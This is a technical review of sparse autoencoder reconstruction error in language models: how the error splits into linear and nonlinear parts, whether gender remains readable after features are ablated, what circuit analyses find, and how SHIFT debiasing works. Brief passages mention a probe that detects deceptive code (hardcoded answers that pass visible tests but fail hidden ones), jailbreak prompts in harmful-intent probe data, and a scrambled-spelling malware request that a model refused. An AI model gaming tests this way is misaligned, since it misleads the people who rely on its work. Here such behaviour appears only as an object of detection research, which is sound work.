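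Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, also consider the possibility that an SAE uses most of its features to cover one common curve in finer and finer detail and fails to learn many rarer properties. In one of their simulations, an SAE with 100 million features discovered only 3 million properties. They do not know whether real SAEs behave this way, and on some more realistic artificial shapes the SAEs soon stopped benefiting from extra features. If real SAEs do neglect rarer properties like this, rare attributes would be the most likely to stay in the error. Gender is common enough that an SAE should learn at least a rough version of it early.

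### How different the two parts are

Engels and colleagues then checked whether the linear and nonlinear errors differ in practice. They took an SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each error. The new SAEs left about 54 percent of the variance unexplained for the linear error and about 59 percent for the nonlinear error.

They also tested how easy the new features were to interpret. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to guess whether the feature would activate on other text. Across 1,000 random features from each SAE, the scores were about 5 percentage points higher for the linear error.

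Both differences are in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but they are small. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error still explained about 41 percent of that error's variance, and its features were nearly as interpretable. This suggests that the nonlinear error is not just noise, so we can't assume it contains no information about people.

Repeating the first regression on each part separately, using 329 SAEs, showed a clearer difference. The activation predicted the squared length of the linear error notably better than that of the nonlinear error. One would expect this if the nonlinear error contained fewer unlearned features.

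They also measured how much each part of the error matters to the language model's predictions. They replaced the activation with the reconstruction plus one part of the error, and recorded how much this reduced the extra cross-entropy (average log loss on the next token) caused by using the reconstruction alone. Both parts helped roughly in proportion to their size, with the linear error perhaps helping a little more. Adding the nonlinear error to the reconstruction cancels everything nonlinear that the SAE did, so the later layers receive a linear function of the original activation. The nonlinear error may therefore help by undoing the SAE's distortions, even if it contains no features of its own.

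Poor feature choices by the encoder do not seem to explain most of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues kept the number of features the same but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that searches the same dictionary for a good combination of features for each activation. The total error fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. They suspect that the search mainly corrects easy linear errors such as shrinkage.

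Their other attempt used SAE reconstructions of the previous layer's residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs that the next layer adds to it. These three reconstructions predicted 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10 percent of the total error. The reconstruction of the same activation predicted 50 percent of the nonlinear error, but some correlation is inevitable because the nonlinear error is by definition the nonlinear part of that reconstruction with its sign reversed.

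Training an SAE on narrower text has a larger effect on the linear error. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. Their SAEs explained 15 to 20 percent more variance than the Gemma Scope SAEs and learned specific features, such as one for infectious mononucleosis. For Gemma 2 9B, the error was smaller than Gemma Scope's, and a linear map predicted less of it.

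FVU-nonlinear was higher, however. It is a share of the activation's variance, so the nonlinear error grew while the total error shrank. The whole dataset has about 50 million tokens, and the SAEs trained on 49 million. If the comparison used the same dataset, it had little unseen text to draw on.

By analogy, an SAE trained on biographies might capture more of the linear content that a general SAE leaves in the error, including content about gender. Ablating the gender features could then remove that gender content too. This is only a reasonable guess, because O'Neill and colleagues did not test attribute removal.

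### What the split implies for an attribute

Let z again be a person's gender, coded +1 or −1, and suppose that some linear function of the activation gives it exactly:

z = a·x + k

Least squares chooses B and c so that the nonlinear error, r, has no correlation with any entry of x. If any correlation remained, a different B would predict the error better. It follows that

Cov(r, z) = Cov(r, a·x) = 0

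*LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for erasing attributes, proves that zero covariance with gender is equivalent to women and men having the same average vector. It is also equivalent to no linear predictor of gender having a lower expected loss than a constant guess. So if gender is perfectly linear in the activation, a linear probe can't predict gender from the nonlinear error better than a constant guess, and any difference between the average errors for women and men must be in the linear error.

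The theorem applies to log loss and other convex losses, but accuracy can behave differently. Suppose the nonlinear error along some direction is 1 for three quarters of the women and −3 for the rest, with the signs reversed for men. Both groups average zero, but guessing "female" for every positive value and "male" for every negative one would be right 75 percent of the time, although a probe that minimises log loss would not find this rule.

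Real activations will not give gender exactly. Let R² now be the share of gender's variance that the best linear prediction from the activation explains. The correlation between gender and any direction of the nonlinear error is then at most

√(1 − R²)

The earlier worked example has noise n with a standard deviation of 0.2 and an R² of about 0.99, so the correlation can be at most about 0.1. Splitting the error by least squares gives the following.

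| Vector | Value | Accuracy of the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2z + n | over 99.99% |
| Whole error | 0.4z + n | 97.7% |
| Linear error | 0.416z + 0.208n | over 99.99% |
| Nonlinear error | −0.016z + 0.792n | 54% |

Gender is almost impossible to predict from the nonlinear error, as the bound implies. It is easier to predict from the linear error than from the whole error, because the linear error is just the activation multiplied by 0.208, and rescaling does not affect a probe's accuracy. The same problem would arise with real data. A matrix B fitted to thousands of noisy examples will almost always be invertible, so a linear probe can recover from Bx everything it can recover from x, even if B has almost erased gender. In the whole error, the nonlinear part acts as noise and may hide such a faint signal. Testing for leakage therefore requires a probe on the whole error,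 since success on the linear error alone is very weak evidence of leakage.

The argument also requires the regression and the probe to use the same kind of data. Engels and colleagues fitted B on general text and left out the first 200 tokens of each passage. On biographies, the remainder from their B could easily correlate with the activation, and then it could also correlate with gender. Using the split therefore requires fitting B again on the biographies. If the probe takes the average activation over each biography, the regression should use those averages too, because quantities that do not correlate token by token can still correlate once averaged.

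With zero covariance, a nonlinear probe could still detect the attribute from differences in spread or shape between the errors for women and men. If the model encodes an attribute nonlinearly, even a linear probe may succeed on the nonlinear error. In the earlier example of an attribute present only at the middle of three values, least squares would leave some of it linearly readable in the remainder.

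## Can a probe trained on the error read the attribute?

In the few tests that exist, linear probes could read simple properties of a text, such as whether a statement is true, from an SAE's reconstruction error. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test for gender or any other protected attribute, before or after ablating features. The evidence for these attributes is indirect. Probes on reconstructions sometimes do worse than probes on activations, and the two vectors differ only by the error.

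### Probes on the error

In a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Tim Hua compared linear probes trained on the activation, the reconstruction and the error. The texts were short statements about which country a city is in. They varied in whether the speaker was "Alice" or "Bob", whether the statement was true and whether it contained "not". Hua probed the vectors at the last token for these three properties and for their pairwise XORs. The XOR of two properties holds when exactly one of them does, for instance when Alice says something false or Bob says something true.

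A linear probe cannot compute an XOR from two separate directions, so it can read one only if some direction in the vector already represents the combination. Hua suspected that language models compute many such combinations, and that SAEs leave them in the error because each is weak and rarely present.

The probes read the XORs more accurately from the error than from the reconstruction, which at first seemed to fit, although they did very well on the reconstruction too. But they also read the three simple properties more accurately from the error than from the reconstruction, or even from the full activation. The same thing happened on datasets that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025).

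The ranking was an artefact of how Hua had trained these probes, which was with AdamW, a standard optimiser for neural networks, without tuning its settings. With L2-regularised logistic regression, accuracy rose for every source, and the full activation gave the highest accuracy.

The likely culprit is the length of the vectors. The error was about half as long as the activation or the reconstruction, and Hua had noticed that AdamW probes are sensitive to length. A linear probe scores a vector x as w·x + b. AdamW changes each weight in w by roughly the same amount per step, however large or small the gradient is, so halving x halves the effect of each step on the score. The probes on the error were in effect training at half the learning rate. If the rate was too high for the activation, the error had the better setting by luck. (Hua blames the untuned settings in general and did not isolate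 this mechanism.)

Scale also affects logistic regression, because the L2 penalty adds λ‖w‖² to the loss. To give the same scores on vectors half as long, a probe needs weights twice as large, which makes the penalty four times as large. Using the same λ everywhere would therefore put a probe trained on the error at a disadvantage, so even the corrected ranking is reliable only if λ suits each vector.

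Bad settings can lower a probe's accuracy on new examples, but they are very unlikely to create it. So a probe can read these properties from the error, even if it cannot read them better than from the activation. Hua ablated no features before probing, so the experiments did not measure leakage in an edited activation. The results for the error still apply after ablation, because ablation leaves the error unchanged.

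The XOR result is harder to interpret. Sam Marks suggested to Hua that SAEs skip these combinations because they are arbitrary and meaningless. Alternatively, the SAE's own thresholds may have made some of the combinations linearly readable, as in the earlier example of an attribute present only at a middle value.

Hua also considered whether the error might be a cleaner source because most features are unrelated to the attribute. If so, subtracting the irrelevant features from the activation before probing should have helped, but it did no better than probing the unmodified activation.

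Tiwari and colleagues provide the only other direct measurement, and the only one with a percentage attached. Besides their truth probe, they examined a probe on Qwen3-8B that detects deceptive code, meaning code with hardcoded answers that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. A linear probe's score splits exactly between the two parts of the activation:

w·x = w·Sae(x) + w·e(x)

About 26 percent of the probe's margin came from the reconstruction and 74 percent from the error. Ablating features barely changed the probe's output on the activation, as expected when most of the output does not depend on the features.

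This figure describes only one probe with fixed weights. The probe was trained on the whole activation, and nothing in its training favored directions that the SAE reconstructs well. A new probe trained on the reconstruction alone might have found another direction and done nearly as well. The result was also different for the truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, where ablating the features most aligned with the probe shifted its output by about 24 percent. The share of a probe's signal that the features carry evidently depends on the property, the model and the SAE.

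### What the reconstruction loses

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the opposite approach and trained probes on the reconstruction to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts mixed harmful requests with ordinary ones, and some contained jailbreaks, which are additions designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. A second set of 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks absent from training.

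They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe on the activation had an AUROC of about 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. The table gives the drop in AUROC from probing the reconstruction instead.

| SAE | Training prompts | Similar new prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
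|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Gemma Scope, further trained on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss is negligible on familiar kinds of prompt. On the unfamiliar ones, the probe on the reconstruction misranked about one pair in twenty, against about one in a thousand for the probe on the activation. Further training on chats removed only about a fifth of the loss.

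Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards information relevant to harmful intent. Something in the error must account for the difference, but it might not be a readable trace of harmful intent. The error might instead cancel a distortion in the reconstruction, and then a probe on the error alone could do badly. They did not report such a probe. Their prompts were also unusual text, which an SAE may reconstruct especially badly. Ordinary online biographies are probably more like an SAE's training data, so the loss for gender could be smaller.

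Kantamneni and colleagues tested a much wider range of properties across 113 datasets, but they probed only selected features. For each dataset, they took the 16 or 128 features whose average strengths differed most between the two classes, trained a logistic regression on them, and compared it with five kinds of probe trained on the activation. With plentiful, balanced data, adding feature probes to the activation probes a practitioner could choose from slightly lowered the average test score. Feature probes also did not help with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and they often generalised worse to altered text.

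In an earlier post about the project, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels attribute such losses partly to information the SAE discards, since it has to represent some 3,500 entries with about 100 features. That agrees with the DeepMind result. But a probe limited to 128 features also loses any information in the thousands of features it ignores, so these experiments cannot show how much information ended up in the error. The DeepMind probes are better evidence of that because they use the full reconstruction.

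In one of the failures Kantamneni and colleagues report, a feature missed some instances of its attribute. The feature, for the phrase "living room", identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not activate on the French phrase. Ablating it would therefore have left the activations for the French sentences unchanged. Any information those activations hold about the phrase must be in other features or in the error, but the researchers did not test which.

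The reconstruction score doesn't measure how much of an attribute is lost, either. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same sparsity while preserving different linearly readable properties. In GPT-2 small, adding a penalty for disagreement between linear readouts of the activation and of the reconstruction reduced that disagreement by about 11 percent without increasing the squared error. However, roughly 9 percent of randomly chosen targets became noticeably harder to read. An SAE with a good FVU may therefore preserve gender well or badly, and finding out which requires a probe.

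### The missing test for gender

Public SAEs have features to ablate. In Kantamneni and colleagues' dataset on whether a historical figure is male, the most informative single feature activates on references to women. They did not try removing this feature and probing what was left.

Even researchers who use SAEs to audit a removal tend to look at the features rather than the reconstruction error. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) examines image generators from which a concept has been erased. The selected features separated images with the concept from images without it at an average AUROC of 0.75 in the original model and 0.55 in the erased one. But the SAEs explained only 51 percent of the variance on average in the original model's activations, so a concept could look suppressed in the features and still be readable from the reconstruction error.

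Tests of other debiasing methods suggest what to expect. One method replaces the 100 entries of a face embedding (a model's vector for an image) that are most associated with gender. According to *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025), a newly trained linear probe predicted gender with 94.7 percent accuracy before the replacement and 94.0 percent after. Removing one direction chosen for gender still left accuracy at 92.9 percent, and removing ten brought it down to 59 percent. If gender is spread this widely in a language model's activations, ablating a handful of features will leave much of it behind. Nobody has measured whether it stays in the remaining features or in the error.

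### How to measure it

A sound test would probe seven vectors on the same biographies: the activation, the reconstruction, the error, the linear error, the nonlinear error, and the edited activation with and without the error. The probe's result on the activation is the baseline. Results on the next four show where the attribute information is, and results on the last two show how much of it remains after the edit.

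The experimenter should first split the people into training, validation and test groups, and use only the training group for everything that depends on the labels: choosing the gender features, calculating averages for the ablation and fitting the probes. The regression that splits the error should also be fitted on the training group. Scoring a probe on the data used for fitting can mislead. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) applied LEACE, the linear erasure method, to embeddings of celebrity photographs. A linear probe fitted and scored on the data used to fit the erasure had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which the method guarantees. On new photographs, linear probes reached 0.54 to 0.55.

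Profession is a bigger confound. Most nurses in the biographies are women, so a probe can predict gender better than chance by detecting nurses. To rule this out, one can balance the number of women and men within each profession or score the probe on each profession separately.

Each of the seven vectors then needs the same scaling before probing. One simple option is to subtract the training mean and divide by a single number so that all the vectors have the same average length. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) standardises chest X-ray embeddings again after LEACE, before training new probes. Equal scaling removes the obvious unfairness in Hua's first comparison, but the best penalty can still differ between vectors, so the experimenter should choose λ separately for each one on the validation group. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh recall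 that some apparent wins for SAE probes vanished once they stopped choosing the best method by its test score.

Linear probes are not enough, because they can miss attribute information that a nonlinear probe can read. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, small neural networks (MLPs) read the erased attributes with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90, while linear probes were barely above chance. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that, on the biographies, gender was still predictable with 98.6 percent accuracy after LEACE, which is designed to remove only linearly readable information.

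A nonlinear probe can also pick up traces too faint to survive a small disturbance. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) trained networks to suppress a property and then probed them with decision trees. The trees had an AUROC of about 0.72 when linear probes were near chance. Adding noise with 10 percent of the activations' original root-mean-square size reduced the trees' AUROC to about 0.50. Before the suppression, their AUROC with the noise was 0.92. Repeating the probes with a little added noise is an easy way to distinguish a robust signal from a fragile one.

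Two controls are essential:

- **Shuffled labels.** Retrain every probe after randomly reassigning the gender labels among people of the same profession. This keeps the link between gender and profession and destroys everything else, so the score shows what a probe achieves from profession and overfitting alone.
- **A random vector of equal norm.** For each biography, replace the error with a vector of the same length in a random direction. A nonlinear probe that still succeeds is reading gender from the error's length. The random vector can also stand in for the error in the edited activation. If leakage is higher with the real error than with the random one, the error's direction contributes information about gender.

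Each biography needs a new random vector, because a linear probe could still read the length from one fixed direction. Ablating the same number of random features, matched for how much they contribute to the activation, also helps. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* uses an energy-matched random control of this kind for its interventions.

The table shows how to read the main patterns, assuming that gender is readable from the activation and that the controls are at chance.

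| Error alone | Edited, error kept | Edited, error dropped | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Readable | Not readable | The error is the source of the leakage |
| Readable | Readable | Readable | Both the error and the remaining features carry gender |
| Not readable | Readable | Readable | The ablation missed some gender features |
| Readable | Not readable | Readable | The error cancels gender in the remaining features |
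| Readable | Not readable | Not readable | Variation in the remaining features drowns out the error's signal |
| Not readable | Not readable | Not readable | The ablation worked, as far as this class of probe can tell |

The reconstruction helps to interpret the first two rows. If a probe reads gender much worse from the reconstruction than from the activation, the SAE has missed part of the attribute. If it reads gender equally well from both, the error only duplicates information that the features carry, and a wider SAE might not help much.

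Probe results on the linear and nonlinear errors deserve less weight, since success on the linear error proves little. If a linear probe clearly succeeds on the nonlinear error, either the model encodes gender partly in a nonlinear way or the regression does not fit the biographies well.

A finding of "not readable" also depends on how much data the experimenter has. With 2,000 test biographies, balanced by gender, the standard error of an accuracy near 50 percent is about 1.1 percentage points, so a score of 51 or 52 percent doesn't show whether the probe can read gender from the error. One way to measure the probe's sensitivity is to add a small gender difference to the error along a random direction, retrain the probe, and increase the difference until the probe detects it. A null result can then be reported with the smallest added difference that the probe could detect.

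## What does the model lose when the error is removed?

A language model can lose most of its ability at a task when researchers remove the SAE errors from its residual stream. In one experiment on Gemma 2 2B, removing the errors at a single token left only 13 percent of the model's performance at choosing between verb forms such as "go" and "goes", which depends on grammatical number (whether the subject is singular or plural). Removing the errors tests whether the model's output depends on them, which a probe cannot do. It is harder to tell whether the model needs information about number from the errors or just works badly on activations that lack their usual errors.

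### The error as a node in a circuit

A circuit is the part of a model that produces a particular behaviour. To find circuits made of features, Marks and colleagues replace the activation x with Sae(x) + e(x) at every place where they have an SAE. The sum equals x, so the model's output stays the same, but the features and the error become separate terms that a researcher can edit one at a time. In the resulting computation graph, every feature at every token is a node, and so is every error. A feature node holds one number, while an error node holds a vector.

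They measure a node's importance by its indirect effect on some score m:

IE = m(text, with the node set to its value on a second text) − m(text)

Suppose the text is "The teacher", the second text is "The teachers", and m is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". If m is −4 at first, and giving one error node its value from "The teachers" raises m to −3, the node's indirect effect is 1. (These numbers are invented.)

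Running the model again for every node would take too long. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the same construction on Gemma 2 2B with 425,984 features, and about 10,700 to 31,100 of them differ between the two texts of a typical pair. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward runs and one backward run:

estimated IE = g · (value on the second text − value on the text)

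Here g is the gradient of m with respect to the node. The estimate is too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so Marks and colleagues use integrated gradients, which average the gradient over ten points between the two values.

The error is added directly to the activation, so its gradient is the same as the activation's. The attribution-patching estimates for the features and the error at one place therefore add up to the estimate for the whole activation. For the same reason, an error node scores highly only if the error differs between the two texts in a direction that affects the output.

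The circuit C consists of the nodes whose estimated effects exceed a threshold. Its faithfulness is

(m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(C) is the average score when every node outside the circuit is set to its mean, m(M) is the full model's score, and m(∅) is the score with every node set to its mean. If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated one 0 and the circuit 3, the faithfulness is 0.75. Completeness applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit. The ideal result there is 0, since a complete circuit leaves nothing behind that can do the task.

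In these tests, "removing" an error means replacing it with its average for that position in the sentence, which removes only what varies from one sentence to another. Dropping the error altogether sets it to zero, which also removes its constant part.

### Subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested Pythia-70M on four kinds of sentence, from simple ones such as "The parents are" to ones with a phrase or clause between subject and verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They measured faithfulness from layer 2 onward, because earlier features mostly respond to particular words.

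Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes retained most of the model's performance. When the researchers removed all residual-stream errors, faithfulness fell sharply, and adding more features to the circuit could not fully restore it. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. One likely reason is that the residual stream contains everything earlier layers have computed, whereas an attention or MLP output is a single addition to it.

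The completeness test seems to support the opposite conclusion. Ablating only a few of the circuit's features eliminated the model's performance, even with every error left in place. If the errors had provided a separate route to the right verb, the model should have kept some of its performance. The errors and features therefore depended on each other, as one would expect if they were successive steps in the same computation.

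This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to remove an attribute and keep the error. Any information about number in the errors wasn't enough for the model to choose the verb. But the ablated features had the largest measured effects on the verb, and someone who picks gender features by reading their descriptions may not find the equivalent set.

Small circuits also explain less than they appear to. For a case study of sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until only 86 nodes remained, few enough to label by hand. That circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21. They also noticed that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits built with better SAEs.

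Error nodes come from using an SAE, so a circuit built from neurons can do without them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B. They used the neurons inside each MLP, before the block mixes them into its output, and ranked them with a different gradient method. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness with no error term. Marks and colleagues had needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of Pythia-70M's performance, but according to Arora and colleagues, earlier work used the MLP's outputs, which need circuits about 100 times as large.

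### Removing and restoring the errors in Gemma 2 2B

In 2025 Taras Kutsyk, with Tim Hua and others, looked more closely at what the error nodes do in Gemma 2 2B, using the Gemma Scope SAEs and sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". As in Pythia-70M, removing the residual-stream errors did far more damage than removing the other errors. The most important error nodes were at the last token ("hate"), where the model has to predict the next verb.

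Kutsyk first had to deal with a problem in the faithfulness score. The replication computed the score for each sentence and then averaged the results. When the model's verb prediction is uncertain, the denominator m(M) − m(∅) can be close to zero, which can make the ratio very large. If the full model scores 0.3, the fully ablated one 0.2 and the circuit 1.2, the faithfulness is (1.2 − 0.2) / (0.3 − 0.2) = 10. A few such sentences can dominate the average.

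The remedy was to keep only the sentences on which the full model scored above 4, which left 16,433 out of 50,538. The average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes then fell from 0.83 to 0.53. Even this average was misleading, because the circuit worked well on about half of the sentences and failed almost completely on the rest. (Averaging m over all the sentences before dividing, as in the formula that Marks and colleagues give, is much less vulnerable to small denominators, though it also hides a split like this one.)

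On the filtered sentences, Kutsyk set the last token's residual-stream errors to their means at every layer except the final two, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. Kutsyk, who had suspected that the errors mainly served to build one layer-18 feature for plural subjects, then restored some later features to the strengths they would have had without the ablation. Restoring a single feature wasn't enough, but restoring about 25 features per layer at layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to roughly 0.75 to 0.9, depending on the variant. Restoring features at layers 16 and 17 had little effect.

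So much of the damage seems to come from later features that the model can no longer compute. If gender works the same way, ablating the gender features at one layer but keeping the error could let gender features reappear several layers later. This is an inference, and the restoration result is weaker evidence for it than it may seem. The restored features were the ones that mattered most for the verb, so restoring them might also repair many other kinds of earlier damage. Kutsyk also acknowledges that a successful restoration cannot rule out other paths from the errors to the output.

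Kutsyk then removed the errors from a few neighbouring layers at a time. Before layer 10, this usually left faithfulness between 0.8 and 1. Removing the errors from eight consecutive layers lowered faithfulness much more, to about 0.3 in the worst case, layers 11 to 18. Ablation can understate a component's importance, though, because other parts of the model sometimes compensate for its removal.

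When Kutsyk removed errors without restoring anything, setting them to zero did more damage than setting them to their means. For features, the choice between zero and the mean made little difference. This suggests that much of what the model needs from the errors is the same for all sentences of this type, so the extra damage from zeroing would not be a loss of information about number.

When features were restored, the order reversed, and faithfulness recovered more fully with the errors set to zero. It reached 1.0 by layers 16 to 19 with 100 features restored. Kutsyk found this counterintuitive, because zeros should be the less natural input, and had no explanation for it.

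### What the model might need from the error

The simplest explanation is that the error contains features the SAE has not learned. Kutsyk doubted this, because about a dozen SAEs in a row would all have to miss them, and agreement is a common task. In the circuit diagram, the error nodes had stronger connections to one another than to the features in the same layers. That could mean the errors share some content passed from layer to layer, but Kutsyk admitted that this may read too much into the diagram.

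Kutsyk preferred the idea that the model computes some features over several layers. Each layer would contribute a piece, and an SAE would detect the feature only once the pieces had added up. The recovery at layers 18 and 19 fits this idea, but missing features that feed into the restored ones could also explain it. Kutsyk and Hua tried to test the idea with crosscoders, which learn one set of features for several layers, but couldn't train good ones.

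Another possibility is that the errors contain redundant features, older and cruder ones that the model developed early in training and never fully discarded. Kutsyk thought that removing the errors did too much damage for them to be only a side mechanism, and the completeness result in Pythia-70M is also evidence against a self-sufficient mechanism.

Finally, an activation without its error may be unlike anything the later layers received in training, so they process it badly. This explanation is hard to dismiss, and it would mean that the error matters even if it contains no information about number.

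A reader of Kutsyk's results suggested separating these explanations by restoring the linear and nonlinear errors one at a time. If only the nonlinear error repairs the model, the errors probably matter because they keep the activation normal. If the linear error repairs it, the model may be missing real features, perhaps weak ones spread over several directions. Kutsyk replied that replacing the errors with those from the other sentence raises the score of the other verb form. A constant correction could not do that, so the errors must contain information specific to the sentence. The reader agreed that this weakened the last explanation, but noted that both could be partly true.

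The proposed test would be hard to interpret because both parts of the error reduced the loss when Engels and colleagues added them back. Swapping each part between a singular and a plural sentence would be more informative than restoring it, because each activation would still have a normal error and only what differs between the two sentences would change. The same swap between "she" and "he" versions of a biography would test whether a model uses the gender information in the error.

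### Is the error worse than random noise?

In a March 2024 report, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and used KL divergence to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. In the residual stream, the change was unexpectedly large, at 2.2 to 4.5 times the change from moving each activation the same distance in a random direction. For attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. Shortening each activation to the length of its reconstruction had almost no effect, so shrinkage of the whole vector was not the cause.

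Gurnee was cautious about the random baseline. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the directions with little variation may have little effect on the model's output. If half of 1,000 dimensions had no effect, a random vector would have about half of its squared length in them, and its component in the remaining dimensions would be only about 71 percent as long as the full vector.

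*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) confirmed Gurnee's measurement and then changed the baseline. Its random directions were differences either between two artificial activations with the same covariance as real ones or between two real activations from other text. Both kinds changed the predictions about as much as the SAE errors did. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers, so the new baselines do not fully explain the errors' effect.

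They also found a flaw in earlier comparisons. Moving an activation towards another one also subtracts some of the original, which has a large effect by itself. This flaw may affect *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), which found that the model is more sensitive to movement towards its own activations than in random directions.

The 2024 finding is therefore no longer good evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but the errors may still contain more than noise. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two real activations is also made of features, so an error full of missing features could do as much damage as this baseline.

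### Errors across many layers

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied a related method to larger models. They replaced a model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs. Without error correction, the largest version for their 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which they chose from those where the original was right but less than 80 percent confident. To study a particular prompt, they add the errors back so that the outputs match exactly, and draw an attribution graph of how the features influence one another.

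The error nodes in these graphs have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so the graphs show what an error influenced but not what produced it. The circuits of Marks and colleagues, however, include connections into errors, which allowed Kutsyk to trace errors from layer to layer.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph the errors account for. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from something other than an error. (It is unrelated to completeness in the agreement tests, and here 1 is ideal.) The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens. For one example prompt, they report:

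| Type of transcoder | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The replacement scores are lower because a path has to avoid errors at every step. In another example, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If errors supply 20 percent of the input at each step, about 60 percent of the influence avoids them over 2.3 steps. If they supply 22 percent, about 40 percent of the influence avoids them over 3.7 steps. These rough estimates are close to the reported scores, which suggests that the two methods differ mainly in the number of steps.

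When someone used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, it refused. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They note that such a prompt is unlike the text they trained the transcoders on.

Treating the error as fixed causes another problem, because ablating a feature at one layer also changes the error at the next. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured this with public TopK SAEs for Pythia models. Ablating one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74 to 89 percent of cases. A newly selected feature jumps from zero to a sizeable strength, even if the activation has barely changed. The features that entered or left the selection changed the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the activation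 changed, and the error changed in the opposite direction to cancel the excess.

Li then tried to predict the effect of an ablation on subject-verb agreement by changing the next layer's features while keeping that layer's old error. The method that better predicted the features was worse at predicting the model's output. It was off by 0.285 on average, compared with 0.146 for the cruder method and 0.237 for assuming no change. The old error no longer matched the new features. Old errors also matter when removing an attribute at several layers, because adding back a later layer's error from the original run could reintroduce what the earlier edit removed.

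Dropping the errors at several layers creates a further problem, because each SAE after the first receives an activation that the earlier replacements have already altered. *RESAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to reduce this problem. It fits a linear map (plus an offset) from one selected layer to the next, and trains the later SAE only on the part of the activation that the map doesn't predict. The final reconstruction adds the map's prediction to the SAE's output.

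On Pythia-1.4B, these ReSAEs explained 78 to 86 percent of the variance in activations, compared with 82 to 90 percent for ordinary SAEs. But ReSAEs gave lower cross-entropy at every sparsity level when all four SAEs received the original activations. Their cross-entropy at the least sparse setting was 2.40, compared with 2.26 for the unmodified model. In the harder test, where later SAEs received the altered activations, ordinary SAEs did better with few active features and ReSAEs did better with 160 or 320. On Gemma 2 9B, cross-entropy in the harder test rose by 0.74 to 1.09 with ReSAEs and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary SAEs.

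Removing a larger error can therefore do less damage if the error lies in directions that have less effect on the model's predictions. But preserving those predictions is a different goal from removing an attribute cleanly. When Poduval and colleagues ablated features on Pythia-1.4B to remove a spurious correlation from a classifier, ordinary SAEs usually did better than ReSAEs.

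## Does removing features debias a classifier when the error is kept?

Ablating gender features can make a classifier almost stop using gender, even if the SAE errors stay in place. Marks and colleagues showed this with a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses. Before the ablation, 87.4 percent of its answers matched the person's gender ("professor" for a man, "nurse" for a woman). Afterwards, 54.0 percent did, compared with the 50 percent expected from a classifier that ignored gender. This result only measures what the classifier uses, so a new probe might still find gender in the edited activations.

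### How SHIFT works

Their method, Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), is for cases where it is impossible to tell from the training data which of two signals a classifier should rely on. They built an extreme case from the online biographies. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts the label perfectly. The balanced set has equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses, and is used to test which signal a classifier has learned.

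The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the classifier. Marks and colleagues freeze Pythia-70M, average its residual stream over all the tokens of a biography at the end of the second-to-last layer, and fit a logistic regression to these averages on the ambiguous set.
2. Find the influential features. They estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features above a threshold. In this case there were 67.
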